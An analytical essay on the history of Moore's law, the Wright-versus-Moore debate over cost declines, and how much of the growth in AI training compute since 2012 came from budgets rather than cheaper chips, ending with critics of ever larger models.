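### Several laws under one name

The 1965 version of the law described the chip with the cheapest components. In 1975 Moore instead counted components on the most complex chips for sale. By 1979, Tuomi reports, he was presenting the curve as an upper limit, and most of the Intel chips on his chart fell below it by a factor of between ten and a thousand. In the 1980s other people began to say that the number of transistors doubled every 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. In later versions, processor power or the computing power that a fixed sum could buy doubled every 18 months.

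Moore's law was a series of predictions that replaced one another as the industry changed, although it looks like a single prediction that held for fifty years. Each version inherited the reputation of the earlier ones.

Between 1965 and 1968, manufacturers also failed to build chips as complex as the law predicted, and Moore's later charts show no chips from those years. Packages had too few connecting wires, and complicated chips cost too much to design unless the maker could sell them in large numbers. According to Tuomi, Moore admitted in 1979 that the industry had never solved these problems. It got around them with calculators and memory chips, which were simple to design and sold in huge quantities.

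In 2002, Tuomi tested the popular versions of Moore's law against Intel's own figures. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about every 54 months during the Pentium generations of the 1990s. Counts then jumped when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors. Doubling that every 18 months would give roughly 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

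These figures refute the 18-month version but fit Moore's own better. Doubling every two years from 1971 gives about 52 million transistors by 2000, within 25% of the actual number, which had grown almost 20,000-fold. Tuomi is right that progress was irregular from one product to the next, but over several decades the irregularities mostly canceled out. Zhang and colleagues later ran a stricter test, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews. They fitted the law to processor data from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years with a range of error. Every actual count fell inside that range.

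Tuomi's evidence on prices is less reliable. He reports that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year in the early 1990s and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts the last figure into a halving every 24 months, but a price that falls 41 percent a year halves in about 16 months. With that corrected, the claim that prices halve every 18 months was far too optimistic for the 1980s and slightly too cautious for the late 1990s. He also cites another estimate of only 17 percent a year for 1995 to 2000. Economists evidently could not agree on how much better a new computer was than an old one, so there was little basis for a precise law of computing prices.

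### From forecast to schedule

By the 1990s the industry was using the trend as a timetable. A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, new light-sensitive coatings and new masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern), and different companies make them. A supplier that is two years early has no customers, and a late one delays everyone else. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, addressed this problem with a *road map* that set out how fine the lines on a chip would have to be and by what year. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, quotes the author David Brock on the effect: "It spelled out what needed to be accomplished, and when."

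Moore agreed that this helped make the law come true. In 1996, in a passage Kelly reproduces, he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it left the curve. He also recalled that once companies noticed a new manufacturing process was arriving every three years, they moved to every two years to get ahead of the competition.

Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who popularized the phrase "Moore's law", gave belief an even larger role. For the law's fiftieth anniversary, he told Rachel Courtland in *Q&A* that it is "not a law of physics". He said that progress on this scale takes a huge effort by many talented people, who won't make that effort unless they expect it to succeed, so their belief "is what causes the thing to happen".

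Mead agreed with Courtland that progress also depended on physics. In the late 1960s, he and his student Bruce Hoeneisen had calculated that transistors would still work at 150 nanometers, about a hundredth of the size anyone had thought possible, so engineers had good grounds for their optimism. But Intel's engineers had also believed in CCD memories, which failed because of alpha particles.

Disk drives provide clearer evidence that companies can choose the pace. Kelly describes how IBM improved the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year for three and a half decades, a rate that kept it comfortably profitable while it owned the patents. In the 1980s smaller firms began improving faster. Around 1990 IBM ordered improvements of 60 percent a year, and by the end of the decade the rate was above 100 percent. IBM could improve slowly only while it had little competition, as Dafoe's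 theory would predict.

Intel made the opposite choice about memory chips. The industry had expanded too fast, and prices collapsed in 1984 and 1985. In Moore's account, quoted by Tuomi, Intel had a leading design for the next generation but would have had to spend about $400 million on factories with no obvious prospect of profit, so it left. Memory chips kept improving without Intel, largely because Japanese manufacturers stayed in the business. This is good evidence that one company was replaceable, though not that all of them were.

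Tuomi doubts that the law drove the industry at all, even as a prophecy. In his view, chip makers were lucky that calculators, personal computers and the web each created new demand as old demand ran short, and that software kept absorbing whatever capacity the hardware makers supplied. This explains why companies could afford to follow a road map, so it is compatible with Moore's account. How much the road map added is hard to measure, because there was no chip industry without one to compare against.

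### Trends older than the forecast

The road map can't explain the trend's first thirty years, and this period leaves the most room for a determinist reading. The Japan Times' *Don't underestimate the power of Moore's law* (2015) calls the law "a quiet rebuke to those who think we control our destiny". The historian Ceruzzi took a similar position in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), arguing that computing power must increase because it can. This view is attractive because the trend survived recessions, changes of management and the shift of memory production from the United States to Japan. A purely social explanation has to account for why such large changes made so little difference.

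But "because it can" skips a step, since the industry could physically have built more complex chips in 1966 than it did.

Kelly offers the most detailed argument for inevitability. Part of it relies on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimates of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at different dates since 1900. The estimates cover five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kelly infers that something more basic than an industry plan must have driven the trend, since no one was planning by Moore's law in 1920.

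The century's growth was less constant than this suggests. A similar chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, or a doubling every four years, and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, or a doubling every two years. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* finds that growth in storage and bandwidth also accelerated, and concludes that the data cannot yet distinguish between several explanations.

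Kurzweil's curve has a deeper problem as evidence that progress comes from the technology itself. The five kinds of hardware it covers can't have had the physics of silicon in common, because vacuum tubes work on different physical principles from silicon chips. One thing they shared was customers, since governments, armies and businesses wanted cheaper calculation throughout the century and paid people to provide it. The curve may therefore reflect steady demand.

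Kelly also argues that some exponential trends did not begin as self-fulfilling forecasts, because people cannot aim at a target they don't know about. Magnetic storage began improving exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article and about fifty years before anyone named the trend. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published similar curves for reading DNA, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that costs were falling that way.

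Kelly is right about that, but a trend can depend on human choices without anyone having a forecast. If engineers aim each year to improve on the previous year's disk by a quarter, and succeed, the growth is exponential even if nobody has plotted it. Once people have plotted the trend, they can use it to coordinate, as the industry did with the road map. The two accounts mostly apply to different periods.

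Kelly thinks Moore's law is inevitable but concedes that "its slope is not", and that computing power might double every month or every decade depending on a society's economy. He expects any civilization that discovers microchips to get at least 25 doublings. Those would take 50 years at two years each and 250 years at ten years each, so he is claiming only that this growth is inevitable eventually.

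His test case was solar power. If belief were enough to produce exponential progress, he argued, solar cells should have shown it too, since they are also made of silicon and investors would have loved it. Yet their price had fallen for two decades "but not exponentially". He was wrong about the prices. In *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?* (2011), Naam plotted the price of solar panels and found an exponential decline, as had nearly everyone else who had plotted it. By 2015 progress was far ahead of Naam's 2011 projection, and prices have kept falling since.

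Solar panels improved more slowly than chips, so Kelly could still say that the material affects the rate. But he can no longer cite them as a technology that people believed in and that failed to follow an exponential curve. Their success also doesn't prove that belief was the cause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* argues instead that solar panels became cheap because factories made so many of them, while research drove the progress in chips.

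### Does progress depend on time or on production?

The idea that production itself lowers costs is older than Moore's law. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every time its *cumulative production* doubles, meaning the total number of units made so far. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed this rule quite well. To compare the two laws, researchers restate Moore's as a claim about cost:

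- Moore's law: C = C₀ × e^(−mt)
- Wright's law: C = B × x^(−w)

Here C is the cost of one unit, t is time and x is cumulative production. C₀ and B are constants that set the starting cost, and m and w determine how fast it falls. Cost depends on time in Moore's law and on cumulative production in Wright's.

But production of a successful technology often grows exponentially too. If x = x₀ × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, Wright's law becomes C = B × x₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg.

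Suppose a device costs $100 and its cost falls 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, which happens every two years. After eight years, orders drop to a steady 2,000 a year.

| Year | Units made so far | Cost by Wright's law | Cost by Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 | 8,000 | $51 | $51 |
| 8 | 16,000 | $41 | $41 |
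| 16 | 32,000 | $33 | $17 |

For the first eight years the two laws give the same figures to the dollar, so no amount of data from those years could distinguish between them. Their figures differ only once production departs from its exponential trend.

If a device's cost depends on time, a buyer can wait for it to become cheap. If the cost depends on production, somebody has to buy the expensive versions first, so cheap computing is partly the result of earlier decisions to buy computers.

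In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six proposed laws, including these two, using data on 62 technologies. They used *hindcasting*, which means forecasting later costs from only the data available up to a past date, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best. Moore's law was "not far behind", and errors grew in a regular way as the forecasts reached further ahead, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

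A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did as well, and by a similar amount. We should expect this if production was growing exponentially in most of the data, so the near tie is weak evidence about which law describes the cause. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to guess future production, which removes some of its advantage in practice.

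Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. In this model, cost falls by some average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested the model on 53 technologies and found that one formula described the spread of forecast errors well for many of them. A forecaster can therefore give a range of costs instead of a single value for each year, and the range widens the further ahead the forecast goes.

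Such forecasts can still be biased. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which expert forecasts and forecasts from both laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

To separate the effect of time on costs from the effect of production, researchers need a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War, when the government ordered more weapons because of the war rather than because prices fell. Output of different products also rose and fell at different times, so cumulative production did not just increase steadily with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and about half to a trend that continued regardless of production.

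This is the best of these studies for judging causes, and it supports neither side completely. About half of the improvement came with time, as a determinist might expect, and about half came because someone placed the orders. The even split may not apply to chips, because a wartime tank factory differs greatly from a modern chip plant. The time trend also depends on people, since it could include research and ideas that workers brought from other factories.

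Both laws concern the cost of a unit. People could stop buying more computers even as computers kept getting cheaper, so forecasting total computing power also requires forecasting spending.

### The speed curve that stopped

As Kelly tells the story, the US Air Force charted the speeds of the fastest flying machines in 1953, hoping to learn what kinds of aircraft to fund. The record had risen from 6.8 kilometers an hour in 1903 to more than 1,000 in 1947 and 1,215 in 1953. The extended curve implied that a vehicle could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. Few people took such dates seriously. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

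The forecast was remarkable, even allowing for people's tendency to retell the successful ones. But the writer Damien Broderick, Kelly's source, says the Moon was within reach "if they wanted to spend the money, and do the research". Both superpowers did want to, for military and political reasons that the chart did not show.

After the Moon landings the curve flattened, partly for physical reasons. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a kilogram in orbit, at about 28,000 kilometers an hour, has more than 500 times the energy it would have had in the record-setting jet of 1953. In the atmosphere, drag and heat add to the difficulty. The curve also flattened because people stopped paying for more speed. Orbital speed is enough to keep a satellite up, and the Moon program needed only somewhat more. Once the United States had won the race, Congress cut the budget. In 1971 it also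 ended funding for an American supersonic airliner, and most passengers have flown at roughly the speed of the first jetliners ever since.

Chips had a physical advantage over airplanes. Smaller transistors were faster, used less power and cost less, so engineers rarely had to give up one improvement to get another. Kelly points out that lasting exponential progress is common in technologies that improve by shrinking and rare in those that improve by getting bigger, because energy needs grow with size.

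In 1995 Moore expected financial limits to slow progress in chips too. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost about $12,000 when he co-founded Intel and would soon cost $12 million. New factories were passing $2 billion. Chip sales had made up about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986, and he calculated that on the same trend they would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025, and all of it by mid-century. Since that was absurd, he concluded that sales growth had to slow while costs kept rising, and that the pace of progress would depend on what the industry could afford.

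## What has driven the growth of AI computing since 2012

Since 2012 the growth of AI computing has depended mostly on how much the buyers of chips were willing to spend.

### From a bedroom to a campus

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal values, called *parameters*. For decades most AI researchers neglected them because other methods worked slightly better. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) recounts in *AI's Scale* that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and other supporters of neural networks suspected their algorithms were wrong. Hinton later concluded that the problem had been "mainly a question of scale", meaning that their networks were too small.

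A larger network needs more examples and a computer that can quickly multiply large tables of numbers. Both became available around 2010. Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford built ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures, and hired about 49,000 people online to label them. Researchers realized that graphics chips, which Nvidia had developed mainly for video games, could do many multiplications at once. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in a yearly contest to recognize ImageNet's pictures. It ran on two Nvidia chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40 percent lower than the best conventional system's.

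For the next two years, a typical project used no more than about eight chips. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100s. A single H100 is far more powerful than Krizhevsky's two chips together. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg posted a picture of Hyperion, Meta's planned site in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan, where it covered much of the island's width.

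MacKenzie takes his growth rate from Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, who estimated that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch AI's newer estimate is fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, training runs become about 3,000 times larger in five years.

Sevilla and Roldán also tested the trend as a forecast. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3×10²³ operations to train. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there gives between 1×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and their estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10²⁵. This test overstates the method's accuracy, because the growth rate comes partly from the years they were testing. A forecaster with only pre-GPT-3 data would have found rates between about three- and sevenfold, depending on which models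 they counted, which predict between 7×10²⁴ and 7×10²⁵ for GPT-4. Their estimate falls within that tenfold range, so the trend was useful, but much less precise than it looks in hindsight.

Growth among the largest models also slowed around 2018, to roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early projects used little of the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and the money to pay for them. The newest part of the trend is the least certain because there is little data on the leading closed models after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges.

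### A theory that favored bigger computers

Companies paid for these clusters partly because they believed that more computation leads to better AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin. A chess program of this kind searches through enormous numbers of moves instead of following a grandmaster's rules of thumb. Sutton thought researchers kept relying on human expertise because computing power looks fixed during a single project. Over a slightly longer period, he wrote, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available".

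This is sensible advice for a researcher, who can do little about the price of chips and should choose methods that will benefit when it falls, but it explains AI's growth less well. Sutton expects more computation because each calculation keeps getting cheaper, which he describes as a generalization of Moore's law. Cheaper calculation lets the same budget buy more computation, but he gives no reason why the budget itself should grow.

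OpenAI was founded in 2015. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the founders believed neural networks would improve with scale, and held an almost "religious" belief that this would not stop. Carver Mead had described a similar faith among chip engineers. OpenAI's researchers then tested this belief by measurement.

### The scaling law of 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The models learned from up to 23 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers then measured each model's *loss* on text it had not seen.

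Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the researchers averaged this over many tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. They found that

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the researchers split the text into tokens. This is a *power law*, which means that multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by a corresponding factor. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent.

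Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, so that it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5 percent:

| Compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |

Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Even with compute growing fivefold a year, that increase would take between eight and nine years.

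The formula applies when the developer has enough data and chooses the best model size for the available compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening in their largest runs, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They had evidence across about eight orders of magnitude of compute, an unusually wide range, but could not tell from it how much further the law would hold.

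The scaling law did for AI companies some of what the road map had done for chip makers, by giving them a rough idea of what the next investment would achieve. Unlike Moore's law, which relates the number of components on a chip to the date, the scaling law relates loss to compute and does not include time.

Later work changed the advice that came with the law. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this recommendation to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of compute,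 because Chinchilla was trained on much more text. Loss still fell smoothly with compute, but developers had been training models that were too large on too little data.

Data quality also matters. Much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, and the language researcher Lonneke van der Plas told MacKenzie that a model trained on all the online text is much worse than one trained on carefully selected text.

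### Lower loss is not the same as usefulness

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with what a customer wants. A model that gets better at predicting the wording of recipes has a lower loss, but it may be no better at finding a bug in a program.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had an unusually large amount of *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. That is only one analyst's view, and better evidence is that OpenAI next turned to *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason through problems and behave usefully.

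From about September 2024, new techniques made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at many tasks, including coding.

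Capability scores also suggest that methods matter a great deal. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first models with this training appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without it. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match.

Altman nevertheless wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He meant mainly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model (inference). By this rule, every tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement. The claim is looser than the scaling law because intelligence has no agreed unit. It also includes inference, which Kaplan's formula leaves out.

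MacKenzie points out that a logarithmic relationship means diminishing returns. Suppose raising a budget from $100 million to $1 billion improves a model by one step. The next equal step requires a budget of $10 billion. The first step costs an extra $900 million and the second an extra $9 billion, so the second is a good purchase only if it is worth about ten times as much.

Altman thinks it is worth that much. AI for Less Suffering quotes another passage of the post, in which he writes that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential" and that he therefore sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. The case for spending more needs both this claim about value and the claim about diminishing returns. The scaling laws give some support to the claim about diminishing returns but none to the claim about value, which depends on what people will do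 with better models.

Many buyers don't need the best model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, while much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models. A company satisfied with last year's performance can therefore get it for a fraction of last year's price. The demand for more compute comes from people who want better models, or who want to use models of the same quality much more.

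### Dividing the growth into its parts

The compute for a training run equals the money spent on computing multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Because the two multiply, the simplest way to measure how much each contributed to growth is to count doublings, which is the same as using logarithms. If compute grows eightfold because spending quadruples and each dollar buys twice as many operations, spending accounts for two of the three doublings and cheaper hardware for one.

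For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, hardware's share is ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4.5, or 22 percent. Epoch AI's latest figures give a similar result:

| | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 2.32 | |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49× | 0.58 | 25% |
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 1.81 | 78% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because the estimates are separate and cover different periods. Epoch AI's price-performance figure is also uncertain, with a range of 36 to 66 percent a year. Combining the extremes of that range with the extremes for training compute puts hardware's share between 17 and 37 percent. So even on the most favorable figures, the falling costs in Sutton's argument account for less than half of the growth.

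Spending plays a smaller role in an older estimate by Epoch AI, which found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year, spending would account for between 54 and 63 percent of the growth, still more than all other factors combined but by a smaller margin.

A second breakdown looks at what developers did with the money. The compute for a run also equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the length of the run, times *utilization*, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. For large models since 2018, Epoch AI found:

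| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

Utilization grew about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with data, which would account for about 7 percent of the growth. Epoch AI leaves it out of the main breakdown because the sample is so small. The first breakdown counts longer runs as spending, since using chips for twice as long uses up twice as much of their working life.

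Developers paid for part of the extra speed too. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold over nine years, or 49 percent a year, which matches the recent rate for the whole market.

The price of a calculation depends partly on business decisions. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, which earns a high margin on its chips. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025. This comparison favors Google, because Epoch AI values Google's chip at what Google pays to have it made and Nvidia's chips at their selling price.

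### Who sets the budgets, and why they rise

Most of the growth, then, comes from budgets, which a small number of people approve. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and only five companies have held it: Google, Elon Musk's SpaceX (through its AI division), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. At the end of 2025, five companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Because a few boards decide so much of the total, the comparison with a country's restaurants, whose total nobody has to justify, is weaker.

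Defenders of the forecast can reply that these boards have less freedom than it seems, because they are responding to customers and competitors. There is good evidence of pressure from customers, and unmet demand gives a company reason to order more chips whether or not it believes growth is inevitable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grew three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not meet demand.

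Axios adds that total spending has risen even as compute gets cheaper, a pattern economists call the *Jevons paradox*. This complicates the breakdown. Suppose the price of a calculation halves, many new uses become worth paying for, and customers triple their spending as a result. Compute grows sixfold, and most of that growth is attributed to budgets, although cheaper hardware caused all of it. The breakdown is correct as accounting, but we can't tell from it how much budgets would have grown if chips had stopped improving.

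The effect of competition is harder to assess. MacKenzie suggests that companies keep spending despite diminishing returns partly because they think the winner will take nearly everything, so even a slightly better model could be enormously valuable. If they are right, each company has a reason to spend more even when the improvement isn't worth the money to anyone else, and persuading one board to hold back would achieve little.

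Anthropic's experience is partial evidence that an AI company can spend far less on computing than its main rival and still gain on it, at least for two years. In 2024 and 2025, its cloud computing bill was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, yet its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. But Anthropic was already one of the world's largest buyers of compute, and its success led it to buy much more. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older data center in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Revenue growth seems to have driven Anthropic's spending on compute at least as much as the reverse.

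Competition can also make a training run smaller. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that this would have taken too much time, data and experimentation while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-5 instead. Its spending on computing for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it was buying more computing power while using less to train its main product.

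## Researchers who argued against ever larger models, 2020–2026

While companies were raising their computing budgets, some AI researchers argued that the field was too focused on size. An early example, *Green AI* (2019), pointed out that models were growing much faster than their results were improving, though it conceded that the extra resources still improved results. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. The pseudonymous writer Gwern observed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the gains had not shrunk or reversed at that size, although many people had expected them to.

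Critics have made three different arguments: that growth is the wrong aim, that good results don't require it, and that it costs too much. People often conflate these, but evidence against one may not weaken the others. For instance, a huge model's brilliant performance doesn't settle who should pay for its electricity.

### Whether growth is a good aim

Hanna and Park (2020), in *Against Scale*, criticized what they called "scale thinking". They were writing about technology companies in general, not the size of AI models. They call a business scalable if it can expand without changing its basic elements. The investor Paul Graham gives a barbershop as an example of a business that can't. Hanna and Park argue that Silicon Valley treats scalability as a moral good, because a system that can't grow seems to waste resources that could have served more people. They say that designers therefore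 reduce people to what is countable and treat users as interchangeable, and that anyone who differs from the expected user gets worse service.

Their alternative is Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual-aid network in Brooklyn that distributed food and money during the pandemic in 2020. Its volunteer programmers chose not to build for rapid growth. They looked for tools that would help volunteers notice differences between people, such as old age or a weak immune system, and adapt the help to each person.

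Hanna and Park are right that growth is only a means, so someone has to say what it is for. Their case against growth itself is less convincing, since a network that feeds one neighborhood does not feed the next one. They also praise the Black Panther Party's breakfast program partly because it gave the federal government a model for a national one, which is a way of scaling up. Large AI models also weaken the link between size and uniformity, since one model can answer a question in Tamil and then help someone else with an American tax form.

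Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, applied a similar worry directly to AI. The two Google researchers distinguish the score that a scaling law predicts from the quality people actually care about, which nobody can observe directly. Their argument has four steps:

1. A score reflects the people whose data went into the test.
2. A larger sample of people contains more distinct groups.
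3. Those groups may disagree about what a good answer is.
4. So the more people a model serves, the more likely it is that a single score misrepresents some of them.

Suppose a new model is 2 points better by the standards of 900 users and 5 points worse by the standards of the other 100. The average rises by 1.3 points, and the developer reports an improvement.

Some of Diaz and Madaio's evidence supports building larger models. They first cite the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model gets worse at each language as it learns more of them, because the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. The obvious remedy is a larger model. Disagreements about values support their case better, because extra capacity can't resolve them. They cite a finding that language models' answers to opinion questions are closer to the average views of Americans, Canadians and Australians than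 to those of people elsewhere. But a developer could publish separate scores for different groups and still build larger models, so the argument is stronger against relying on a single measure than against growth.

### Whether good results require it

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) attributes AI's rapid progress to the way its researchers work. They share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on public tasks with a leaderboard. A researcher can therefore reproduce a rival's result within minutes, change something, and post a better score. In his view, progress slows if any of these practices is missing. Netflix's $1 million contest to improve film recommendations had shared data and a leaderboard, but contestants couldn't build on one another's code. Donoho thinks that if AlexNet had not won the ImageNet contest in 2012, some other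 method would have attracted the same investment and improved in much the same way.

Donoho also argues that ideas can replace hardware. The fast Fourier transform, a method from the 1960s for splitting a signal into its frequencies, reduces the work from about n² steps to about n × log n. For a million data points, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Communications networks and smartphones relied on such methods. Donoho argues that without products like these, the public would not have kept buying faster chips and investors would have stopped funding Moore's law. If so, the growth of hardware depended on work on algorithms.

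It is hard to tell how much of AI's progress these practices explain, because computing power grew at the same time. Donoho estimates that the world's supply grew perhaps 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began. The leading companies have since stopped sharing most of their methods and have continued to advance. But the best freely available models are only some months behind theirs, which fits Donoho's claim that one lab's discoveries soon spread to others.

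Donoho predicted in October 2023 that training costs "simply can't scale by another 100 or thousand" as they had in the previous decade. The prediction hasn't failed yet, but it looks likely to. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would be about 50 times their October 2023 level by the end of 2026 and would pass 100 times that level around the middle of 2027. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure is already about 90 times its 2023 average, though that includes serving customers.

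The computer scientist Sara Hooker offered more direct evidence. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was objecting to laws that treat a model's training compute as a sign of how dangerous it is, and listed several small models that outperformed much larger ones:

| Smaller model | Parameters | Larger model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | Falcon 180B | 180 billion |
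| Gemma 27B | 27 billion | Falcon 180B | 180 billion |
| Command R 35B | 35 billion | Falcon 180B | 180 billion |
| Aya 23 8B | 8 billion | BLOOM | 176 billion |

To show that these were not isolated cases, Hooker used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by average score on a set of tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense. Over two years, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent. More and more large models scored below the best small one.

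These comparisons count parameters, which are a poor guide to compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so although Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, it took only about five times as much compute. Llama's victory is still impressive at that ratio. But even the smaller model took a lot of compute to train, about 7×10²³ operations, which is more than twice as many as GPT-3.

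Some small models also perform well because they learned from large ones. In *distillation*, a large "teacher" model generates examples used to train a smaller "student" model. Hooker lists this among the techniques that make up for a model's smaller size and cites Aya 23 as an example. A company can then serve customers with the small model, but someone has to train the large one first.

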